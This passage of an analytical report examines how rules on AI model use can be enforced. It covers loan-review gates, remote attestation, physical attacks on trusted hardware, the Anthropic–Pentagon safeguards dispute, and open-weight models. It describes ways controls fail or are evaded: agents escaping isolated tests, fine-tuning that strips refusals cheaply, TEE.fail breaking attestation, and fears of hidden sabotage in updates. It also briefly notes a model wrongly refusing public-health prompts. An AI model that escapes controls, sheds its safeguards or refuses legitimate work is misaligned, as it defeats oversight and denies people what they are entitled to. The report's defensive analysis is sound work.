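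Isolation can also fail. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from supposedly isolated tests. Hempel and colleagues cite such incidents as a reason to control an agent's effects, whatever caused its behaviour. For their own guarantee, they assume that the agent can't escape the virtual machine and that nobody has left another channel open.

Some channels don't involve software. A loan officer can telephone Mrs Okafor and tell her that the bank has turned her down. The ledger will contain no refusal, but she will probably take her business elsewhere.

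### Actions the gate can't interpret

The ledger can require a signature for every entry marked "refused", but the loan system may have other ways to end an application. It could mark the application as withdrawn by the applicant, close it because of missing documents, or offer a loan at an interest rate nobody would accept. None of these entries is marked "refused", so the rule wouldn't require a signature. A developer might even bypass the rule unintentionally, by writing a job that closes every application older than 60 days to clear a backlog.

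The lender should therefore require a signature for any entry that ends an application without the loan the applicant asked for. Even then, the loan system could leave an application unanswered for six months. A gate can't make the system act, so the lender would also need an alert for applications that have waited too long.

The broker has the same limitation at a higher level. It confirms that a change matches its certificate, but if the approval service has certified a dangerous change, the broker still carries it out. Zhou and Zhang make the related point that the precision of controls on web requests and running programs depends on how well the written rules correspond to what the gate observes. "Don't refuse a loan without review" is a clear instruction to a loan officer, but the ledger can apply it only as a list of entry types, which someone has to keep up to date.

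### Reviewers who approve without looking

The signature proves that someone used the officer's key, but not that she read the file. Khan makes the same point about SoundGate, which ensures that a rejection takes effect but can't improve the decision. He mentions automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation, as a known problem with human approval. An officer who has agreed with the model 300 times in a row may well stop opening the payslips.

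If she does, the ledger will accept every refusal, and the lender will have a complete set of valid signatures for reviews that never happened. That may be worse than having no gate, because managers and regulators will have less reason to look for a problem.

The review system can make careless approval harder. It could keep the signature button inactive until the officer has opened the documents, or ask for her own decision before showing her the model's. It could also record how long she spends on each case. An officer determined to finish quickly can still open the documents without reading them, so these measures mostly help prevent carelessness that comes from habit or fatigue.

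A better test is to mix in invented applications where refusal is plainly wrong, such as one where the model has misread a monthly salary as an annual one. Suppose an officer approves ten of these in a row. If she normally caught even half of such errors, and each case were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

The lender could reasonably conclude that she isn't reading the files. It would then have to find out why, and the reason may be her workload. If the model recommends 400 refusals a day and a proper review takes six minutes, the reviews take 40 hours, which is a full day's work for five officers. If the lender assigns only one officer, that person can't review every refusal properly, however carefully the lender designed the gate.

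## What can attestation prove about the software making the call?

The lender runs its own ledger, so a regulator or a model provider has only the lender's word that the ledger requires an officer's signature. Remote attestation, in which a machine sends an outsider the kind of hardware-rooted statement introduced earlier, could give either one better evidence. It could distinguish the two hypothetical lenders from the start of this report, whose programs sent identical requests but handled the answers differently.

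### From a challenge to a decision

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles and terms that engineers commonly use for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it as an informational document, not a standard, so it doesn't define a message format.

| Role | Task | In the lender's case |
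|---|---|---|
| Attester | Supplies evidence about its own software | The server that runs the loan system |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Says what approved software looks like | An auditor who has read the loan system's code |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the approved values | A checking service |
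| Relying party | Acts on the result | The model provider |

Suppose the provider wants to serve only lenders whose loan system includes a review screen. The check could then run as follows:

1. The verifier sends the lender's server a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The server measures its software by hashing it. Fixed code in the hardware hashes the program that starts the computer, that program hashes the operating system, and the operating system hashes the loan system. Each layer measures the next before starting it.
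3. The hardware signs the hashes and the nonce with a key that the loan system can't read.
4. The verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the hashes are on its list of approved values.
5. The provider receives the result and decides whether to serve the loan system.

If a developer removed the review screen, the loan system's hash would change and the verifier would no longer find it on the list. If the lender sent a copy of yesterday's statement, the nonce would be wrong.

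The nonce shows that the hardware signed the statement after the challenge, but the measurement itself may be older. A server might measure its software when it starts at 6 a.m. If an attacker uses a flaw to alter the running program at 10 a.m., a statement signed at noon can still contain the 6 a.m. hashes. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for checking that such values are still current. They also note that a machine can change immediately after producing its evidence, so a verifier can limit the age of the evidence it accepts but can't reduce that age to zero.

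A dishonest lender could also run the approved loan system on one machine, where it passes every challenge, and send requests from an unapproved system on another. Preventing this requires tying the evidence to the machine that sends the requests. For example, the approved system can create a secret key inside its protected environment and include the matching public key in the signed statement. The provider then accepts only requests signed with that secret key.

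### Making access depend on the result

Attestation enforces a control when someone withholds something the software needs until the check succeeds. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that sells devices containing an encrypted machine learning model. The manufacturer sends the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation, so a customer who has modified his device can't run the model.

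A provider could treat access to its own model the same way. After a successful check, it could issue the loan system a credential that lasts an hour and refuse requests made with any other key. A lender that swapped in a build without the review screen would lose access to the model within an hour. Tying the credential to an approved build gives the provider some control over rule A, where filters and logs give it almost none, because the same build decides what happens to the answer. None of the access programmes described earlier requires this.

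The lender would then depend on one more service. If the verifier is unavailable, the check fails and loan assessments stop. The verifier could instead issue a result that the loan system keeps and presents repeatedly, like a passport. That helps during an outage, but the result may remain in use after the software it describes has changed. In the alternative, the relying party itself forwards the evidence to the verifier, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to an employer's background check.

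### Attesting the calling application

Attestation of this kind is already available to ordinary phone apps. *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes how developers use App Attest, Apple's service. The app creates a key on the device, and Apple certifies the key. The developer's server checks that the certificate leads back to Apple, and that the attestation contains the server's one-time challenge and names the right app. The server can also determine the app's version and whether the copy came from the App Store, a test programme or somewhere else. Later, the app signs important requests with the same key, and each signature carries a counter that must be higher than the last.

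Google's Play Integrity service lets a developer check whether the app is unmodified, whether the user got it from Google Play, and whether it is running on a certified Android device, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. Optional verdicts cover risks such as known malware and other apps that might be recording the screen. On devices with Android 13 or later, the verdicts depend on a key that Google places in the hardware, as Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains.

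A standard Play Integrity request takes a few hundred milliseconds on average, and the older kind, which makes a fresh assessment each time, takes a few seconds. By default an app can make 10,000 requests a day across all its users, so an app that checks each user ten times a day would need a higher limit beyond 1,000 users. Apple's limits seem generous. A developer in the forum thread *Questions About App Attestation Rate Limiting and AppID-Level Quotas* quotes Apple's advice to add no more than 10 million users a day per app.

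9to5Google (2024) reports Google's claim that apps using Play Integrity see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. But developers who chose the service may well have taken other precautions too. Google also warns that abusers commonly obtain valid results from real devices and hand them to bots, which then attack from modified or simulated phones. To counter this, Google reports how many results a device has requested in the past hour. Apple offers a similar count of the keys created on each device, because one compromised phone could supply valid attestations for many altered copies of an app.

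Both services send their results to the app developer's server. If a tutoring company's server passes students' questions to a model, the company may know that each question came from its genuine app, but the model provider sees only requests from the company. The lender could use these services if its loan officers review cases on tablets, because the review system could reject approvals sent by an altered copy of the app. The services don't cover the loan system, which runs on a server. To attest to that system, the lender would need a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and can attest to it.

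### Attesting the server that runs the model

The customer can also ask for evidence about the provider. Outsiders usually can't check a cloud AI service's claim that it doesn't store conversations, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argued in 2024 when the company launched a service of that name. The service handles requests that need a larger model than an Apple device can run. It is meant to keep nothing after answering, give Apple's staff no special access while it runs, and let outside researchers verify both properties.

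Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would also go to Google's cloud, on machines with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Apple devices accept only server software that Apple has approved, whoever owns the data centre. Apple says it will publish all the software for inspection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple also developed open-source software for the layer beneath the protected machines, so that outsiders can examine that layer too.

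Apple described the protections on Google's cloud as ramping up over a summer preview, so they weren't complete at launch. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that sets up the servers. An audit can cover things a hash can't, such as whether staff followed procedures over a year.

Google's Private AI Compute is a comparable service for its Gemini models. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof record of its server software. Devices will be able to check the software before they send personal data.

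Other organisations can rent similar hardware. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists offerings from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google is previewing protected machines that use a cheaper Nvidia chip than the H100, and that the digital certificate issuer DigiCert provides attestation independent of Google's. Apple's arrangement with Google gives little idea of what such protection costs at scale, because its financial terms are undisclosed. Ansari found no attestation in the model interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon, so a lender that only buys access to a model has fewer options.

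With an attested server, the lender could confirm that applicants' payslips weren't being stored. It could also confirm which filter was running. If the approved software included a classifier for questions about ethnicity, the provider couldn't remove it without changing the hash.

But a server that keeps no data leaves no records for monitoring, the same problem that zero data retention creates. To offer both privacy and monitoring, a provider would have to build the comparison into the protected software and let customers see what it counts.

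### Attesting a single answer

Checking the server doesn't give a customer proof of where a particular answer came from, but a signed record could. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) describes a proposed "attested inference receipt" that links the model's identity, hashes of the request and answer, and the state of the machine. Receipts are numbered in sequence, so an auditor who receives numbers 41 and 43 knows that 42 is missing.

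An applicant disputing a refusal could use such a receipt to show what the model recommended and what information it used. Receipts might also have exposed what Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing, since a genuine receipt for one of Claude's answers wouldn't name Kimi as the model.

Das points out that a receipt only records what happened, so the customer still gets the answer if the receipt is missing. He also argues that attesting a platform at the start of a session doesn't authorise each later release of information. His own design holds back each piece of sensitive data about a model, such as its internal activity, until that piece passes a check at the exit. The check needs a count that nobody can turn back. Suppose the lender's compliance team is allowed 100 ethnicity estimates and has used them all. If an administrator restores the machine from a backup made after the twentieth, it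 will run the same approved software and pass attestation, but its count will show 80 remaining.

Das describes himself as an independent inventor, and his document is a working draft that expires in March 2027. The receipts are also still in draft, so the lender can't yet demand them as an established standard. Hashing and signing an answer takes very little computation, so the main obstacle is adoption.

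A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced this answer from this request. The customer can check the proof without seeing the parameters, and a provider that had substituted a cheaper model couldn't produce a valid proof.

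The provider has to turn every step of the model's arithmetic into part of a mathematical statement and prove it, which takes many times as much computation as producing the answer. If the factor were 1,000, an answer that took two seconds would need more than half an hour of computing for its proof. That might be acceptable for one disputed refusal in court, but not for a loan officer with an applicant in front of her.

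Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation. If someone typed the applicant's income as €1,800 instead of the €2,800 on her payslip, the proof would correctly show that the model recommended refusal for a person earning €1,800.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the first two, Wiretap and Battering RAM, worked only against processors with an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, also worked against the newer type, and so against the latest protections from Intel and AMD.

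TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system and physical access to the server, so that the attacker can attach a small, inexpensive device to its memory. The machine's owner has both. After an attack that takes about three minutes, outsiders can no longer rely on the processor's isolation or its signed statements. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also broke attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips, because Nvidia's protection depends on the processor's.

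Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges the research but maintains that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek. That may satisfy a bank that rents a server and worries about hackers on the internet, but it doesn't help someone who wants proof from a machine's owner, because the owner can open the case.

The machine's location therefore matters as much as what it signs. If the loan system runs in the lender's basement, the model provider should give its attestation little weight against a determined lender. If it runs in Google's data centre, the lender's staff can't physically access the memory, but the provider has to trust Google's guards and technicians instead. Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that a verifier may want to accept only specific machines in a secure place, even if the manufacturer would vouch for many more.

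Apple added such safeguards when it moved onto Google's cloud. It records every machine in the service in a log that nobody can edit afterwards, so an attacker can't add one unnoticed. For components that could leak users' data, it requires evidence rooted in chips from at least two independent companies, so breaking one company's signature shouldn't be enough to fake that evidence. Apple also says it doesn't rely solely on the trusted execution environment, and treats everything from the firmware to the application as code that outsiders must be able to inspect. These measures make attacks harder, but most lenders don't have the money or bargaining power to copy them.

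### An approved build and an unread file

If the hardware is sound and the lender's server passes every check, the provider knows that the loan system started from the build its auditor approved. The provider also knows that this build shows a review screen before it records a refusal.

Attestation doesn't show the provider whether anybody read the file, because an officer who clicks through 400 cases a day uses the same approved build as one who studies each payslip. The hash also doesn't show whether the build works properly. If the screen counts a closed window as approval, as in the earlier example, attestation shows only that the lender is running that build.

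Someone can disable the review step by changing a setting, without touching the code. For example, the loan system might require review only for refusals of loans above a certain size, and read that size from a database. If an administrator changes it from zero to €1 million, nearly all refusals will skip review, but the program's hash will stay the same. An auditor would have to ask for such settings to be included in the measurement or hard-coded.

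The lender could also use the recommendations outside the approved system. If that system exports its results to a spreadsheet every night, another program could read the spreadsheet and send the letters. This is the problem of complete mediation again, and it suggests that the outsider should ask for attestation of the ledger as well as the loan system. The ledger's signature check is much less code to read than the loan system, and every refusal has to pass through it. If a regulator knows that the ledger is running the approved check, they also know that no refusal enters the books without an officer's key, whichever program proposed it.

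Attestation can also help enforce rule B. The lender could build a version of the loan system that sends the model only fixed templates, with no free text or surnames. If the provider tied the lender's credential to that build, the analyst couldn't use the credential for her surname questions even if she copied it, though she could still use the chatbot on her phone.

The office assistant is a harder case, because it is supposed to pass on whatever staff type. It could be genuine, up to date and running on approved hardware when the analyst asks it where the surname Okafor comes from. Attestation would correctly identify the assistant to the provider, but it wouldn't show whether the analyst should be asking. Birkholz and colleagues draw the same distinction between a sound machine and an authorised one. A company that can verify that a laptop is healthy still wouldn't let every healthy laptop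 of that make onto its network.

### Who approves the software

A hash doesn't describe the program it came from, so someone has to list which hashes are acceptable. If the lender supplies that list, it can approve a build with no review screen, and the build will pass every check. The list has to come from someone with a reason to reject that build, such as the provider, a regulator or an auditor they trust.

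If 200 applications each released one update a week, the person approving builds would have to review 10,400 a year. A lender that waited three weeks for approval of a security fix would run software with a known flaw in the meantime. If the approver accepted small changes without checking them, one of those changes could remove the review step. It would be more practical to keep the review step in a separate component that rarely changes, and to attest only that component and whatever could alter or bypass it.

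Apple avoids this difficulty in Private Cloud Compute by writing the software, approving it and selling the devices that check it. Apple also publishes the software, which limits the power this gives the company because researchers can look for software that breaks Apple's promises. But researchers can't approve an alternative that Apple devices would accept.

With phone apps, the approver also influences who can take part. A developer who wants to use App Attest has to register the app with Apple. Since Google tightened its rules in May 2025, an app that uses Play Integrity on Android 13 or later must have been installed or updated by Google Play to pass the check, according to Android Enterprise's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*. An identical, unmodified copy that an independent developer distributes from her own website will therefore fail. If a model provider required apps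 to pass this check, her app would have to go through Google Play to reach the model.

Users can fail for similar reasons. *Google Play's latest security change may break many Android apps* (Android Authority, 2025) reports that the stricter checks make some apps much harder to use on rooted phones, whose owners have taken full control of the system, and on phones with custom versions of Android. Some of these owners cheat, but others install a different version for better privacy or because the manufacturer has stopped sending updates. A certified phone can still receive the top verdict when its last security update is eleven months old.

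Approvers don't have to tie attestation to one company's app store. Guidance for Germany's digital identity wallet, published by the interior ministry (BMI), calls for Google's verdicts on Android. It adds that an app can also prove a phone's state directly from the key in the phone's hardware, which could support versions of Android without Google's services. Someone would then have to decide which of those versions to trust and keep that list up to date.

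## What can still be enforced when the customer runs the model?

A provider's account checks, classifiers and logs work only on requests that reach its servers. If the customer runs the model on its own machines, its requests don't go there. The lender could get a copy by downloading a free model or by negotiating with a provider to install one. The details of private installations are usually confidential, but a 2026 lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon made some of them public. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon keeps its model in the cloud, so the two arrangements can be compared.

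### Claude on the Pentagon's systems

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to allow any lawful use, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives his reasons. He considered today's models too unreliable for such weapons. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of a person's whole life.

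A breach of the weapons limit, like a breach of the lender's rule A, happens after the model has answered, when nobody checks the target. A breach of the surveillance limit is like a breach of rule B because it begins with what someone asks the model to work out about people.

Anthropic could do little to enforce either limit, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes interrupt it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't intervene. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so its usage policy is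 purely a contract. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before they use it.

The government at first described Anthropic as a much more powerful supplier. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, wrote in March that it could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that it had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said this demand was made at a meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Requiring a call is not a technical control, because an officer can send the prompt without calling. But it could delay officers who respect the contract, so his complaint had some basis.

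The government's argument changed. On 17 March, Michael thought Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers then described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide sabotage in an update.

Anthropic itself supplied the evidence that it has no access, and it had a legal interest in showing this. The evidence is still convincing because the Pentagon controls the systems and could have presented signs of a remote connection, but didn't. The worry about updates is harder to dismiss on technical grounds. Testers can find a refusal only if they try a prompt that triggers it, and they can't try every prompt. But the government conceded that this applies to every company's models, and the court found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage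 its own models.

### Two courts on the same safeguards

The government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed it to exclude the company from defence work. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic's conduct didn't fit that description. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on AI. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreement, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

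On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would fail when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

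The courts were largely describing different moments when they seemed to disagree about whether Anthropic could enforce its policy by technological means. Lin accepted that it couldn't. Before delivery, Anthropic can train Claude to refuse certain requests, and those refusals remain when the model runs on the Pentagon's network. After delivery, Anthropic can't add a refusal or find out whether one has worked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic had control after deployment, and that the majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

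A trained refusal would also enforce the surveillance limit poorly. The Pentagon's terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and if an analyst pastes in a year of someone's phone records and asks who that person's friends are, the model may be unable to tell whether the person lives in the United States or abroad. The best-documented refusals in the California case involved neither limit. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the US public health agency, the CDC, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

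The appeals court's reading could discourage other suppliers from keeping control of their products. National Law Review warns that the reading could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer that doesn't pay. The government could then have legal grounds to exclude a company for having an enforcement point that the government doesn't control.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since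 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive, which is weak evidence for a forecast.

The Pentagon began replacing Claude without waiting for the outcome. In September, Michael said that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that users of Maven, a military system supplied by Palantir, had tried models from OpenAI and xAI and liked them. Eight months after the designation, the Pentagon told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had kept its own models out of the two uses, but the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers with different terms.

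### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February, the day after the government moved against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argues that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's because the model runs only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs and updates. Security-cleared OpenAI staff also work with the government, and OpenAI could end the contract if the government violated it.

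| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's cloud deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the safeguards | The customer's side | OpenAI |
| Can the provider's systems check prompts? | No | Yes, with classifiers |
| Changing safeguards after delivery | Only by supplying a new model | OpenAI can update its classifiers |
| Source of this information | Court findings that the government didn't rebut | OpenAI's own description |

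This arrangement gives OpenAI an enforcement point that Anthropic lacked. Suppose analysts begin asking for profiles of Americans in wording the classifiers miss. If OpenAI notices, it can retrain a classifier and install it. Anthropic wouldn't see the prompts, and even if someone told it about them, it would have to train a new model and wait for the Pentagon to accept it.

OpenAI says its setup will let it "independently verify" that the government doesn't cross these lines. No public test supports this claim. The announcement gives no error rates for the classifiers, and the outside researchers who routinely break the safeguards of public chatbots can't test those on a classified network.

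Classifiers would also help less with the weapons limit than with surveillance, because they can't detect whether a person checks a target. OpenAI argues that its deployment can't power fully autonomous weapons because these would need a model on the weapon itself. That seems right for a drone that has to react without a connection. But a model in the cloud could pick 50 targets in the evening, and someone could load the list onto drones that fly the next morning. OpenAI's cleared staff might notice if they see enough of the operation.

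The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. The published text gives a date for the directive on testing such weapons, 25 January 2023, but includes no date in the clause about human control. If the Pentagon dropped its policy of requiring human control, it and OpenAI might disagree about what that clause still forbids.

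On 2 March OpenAI added wording to the contract against intentional domestic surveillance, including the use of personal data bought from companies, a practice Amodei had criticised. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Both changes improve the contract, though "intentional" is open to dispute when a search for foreigners also collects information on Americans.

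### What disappears with open weights

Anthropic at least knew who had Claude Gov and could decline to supply the next version. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives up even that. Anyone can download them, and no provider then checks an account, logs a prompt or runs a classifier. The user decides whether to install such controls. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer is unlikely to learn of a breach and can't take back the copies.

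The refusals that the developer trained into the model come with the download, but the user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to undermine a model's safeguards, at a cost of less than $0.20. It also cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. Many users wouldn't have to do this themselves, because people share modified models. By 2025, Hugging Face, a popular website for publishing models, hosted more than two million models.

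Gomes points out that the $0.20 attack also worked on a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. He concludes that limits on publishing weights leave the main weakness in place. But a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, run classifiers on the altered model's answers and close the customer's account. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this, so the same weakness is much more serious in an open model.

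### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, developers repeatedly fine-tune the model as an attacker would, then adjust it so that its refusals survive. But the defence may fail if an attacker chooses different examples, trains for longer or changes the training settings. According to Gomes, the AI Security Institute concluded in 2025 that such techniques were still insufficient. His own 2026 list of threats from open models begins with the removal of safeguards by fine-tuning.

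Filtering the training data has given more encouraging results. If a developer removes texts on dangerous biology before training, the model has little of that knowledge for an attacker to unlock. In 2025, researchers from the AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported that small models trained this way withstood far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added afterwards, and were about as good at unrelated tasks. However, the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering mainly hinders attackers who don't already have the right documents.

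This suits rare, specialised knowledge that few honest users need. It wouldn't work for rule B, because the connection between surnames and ethnic origin appears in novels, news reports, football line-ups and family histories. A developer that removed all that text would damage the model's knowledge of history and language. Even then, the analyst could paste a table of surnames and their origins into the prompt and ask the model to match her applicants against it, which is an ordinary clerical task.

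### Locking the model itself

A model lock addresses a different problem, that of someone obtaining a copy without permission. The owner distributes a damaged version of the model and gives the missing part, the key, only to authorised users. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock called ADALOC, which uses some of the model's own weights as the key.

ADALOC relies on the observation that a network's performance depends heavily on a small share of its weights. In each layer, the owner scores each neuron by adding up its weights, ignoring minus signs. A neuron with weights 0.9, −1.2 and 0.4 scores 2.5. The owner records the positions and weights of the highest-scoring neurons, by default the top 5%, as the key, and sets those weights to zero in the copy it distributes. An authorised user restores the full model by writing the recorded weights back.

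Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the locked model's output can still vary between inputs. If α is the share of weights removed and L is the number of layers, the main part of the variation shrinks to at most

(1 − α)ᴸ

of what it was. With 5% removed, this is 0.95¹²¹ ≈ 0.002 for a network of 121 layers, so the locked model would give almost the same answer to everything. For a network of 12 layers it is 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, which on its own would hardly guarantee a useless model. The case for locking shallower networks therefore depends more on experiments than on the proof.

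ADALOC's main advance over earlier locks is that the owner can update the model without breaking the lock. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network, which can repair the damage that a lock depends on. With ADALOC, the owner fine-tunes only the weights in the key. An update is then just a new key, so authorised users don't have to download the whole model again.

Wang and colleagues tested ADALOC on six image and language models, including BERT and ResNet-152. With the key, the updated models matched or outperformed fully fine-tuned models. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test of sorting images into 100 categories, fell to 1.02%, about the same as guessing. Earlier locks still allowed accuracies of up to 87% after updates. These models are much smaller than current chatbots and mostly sort inputs into categories, so the results don't show that the lock would work on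 a large model that writes text.

The attacker in this research has the whole locked model and can fine-tune it, but has only a limited amount of suitable data. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a supercomputer could take millions of years to work out the missing weights of a multi-layer network. However, an attacker with plenty of data might be able to train working replacements from scratch, without recovering the original weights.

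None of this restrains an authorised user who misbehaves. Once the lender has the key, it can send loan refusals without review, ask the model about surnames or fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. It can also give the key to someone else. For a model with 7 billion weights, 5% is 350 million numbers, or about 700 megabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a memory stick.

The owner could release the key only to machines that pass attestation, as in the earlier example of the encrypted model, and withhold the next key from a customer that had broken the rules. But the hardware would then be providing the control, and the owner would still have to detect the breach. Wang and colleagues assume trusted hardware stores the keys and don't consider attacks on it.

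### Identity checks, chip licences and location

Someone who downloads an open model still needs hardware to run it. The largest models need many specialised chips, which most organisations rent from cloud companies. A cloud company can check who its customers are and see how many chips they use and for how long. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report their large AI training runs. The department hadn't finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later.

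Governments can also control the chips. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Gomes reports that the US Justice Department broke up one network that had used false paperwork about the chips' destinations to ship at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In May 2025, the new administration announced that it would rescind a wider set of export limits covering most of the world.

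A chip that needs a licence to keep working would make smuggling less rewarding. The chip would accept only licences signed by the issuer, each covering that chip for perhaps three months or a set amount of computation. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until the owner obtained a new one. The issuer could refuse to renew the licence of a chip reported missing. This is still mostly a proposal, and chips sold without the feature would keep working without a licence.

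Location checks rely on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia, and a trusted server in Singapore sends one of them a challenge that only that chip can sign. If the signed reply arrives 12 milliseconds later, the signal travelled for at most 6 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,200 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can make a nearby chip look distant.

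Members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require exporters to report chips that end up in the wrong place. It had not become law by the end of 2025.

These controls can limit who computes, where, and how much, but they rarely show what the computation is for. A cloud company that knows a customer has rented eight chips for a month may not know whether the customer is translating novels or profiling voters. If the customer rents the protected hardware described earlier, even the cloud company can't see the work. A location check might confirm that a chip is in a bank's basement in Madrid, but not show whether the bank is following its own rules.

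The amount of computation is informative mainly when it is huge. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a scale that few organisations can afford. Asking a model about surnames takes almost nothing by comparison. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations per token. If the analyst asks about 300 surnames and each takes 100 tokens, the total is

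300 × 100 × 14 billion ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations

This is more than 20 billion times smaller than the EU threshold. A chip that performs 10 trillion operations a second could do it in under a minute. Gomes points out that the fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals also uses far too little compute to reach such thresholds.

### Should chip controls replace limits on open models?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that governments should put controls into chips instead of restricting open models. Most countries can't train an advanced model. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and in 30 of those the data centres offered the chips AI needs. Organisations elsewhere can send their data to a foreign company or download an open model and adapt it. If governments restrict downloads without offering an alternative, he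 expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can monitor them.

He would let developers publish weights widely and have chips attest to what they were running, record training runs, and limit the computing power available to software without attestation. An international body would oversee this, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

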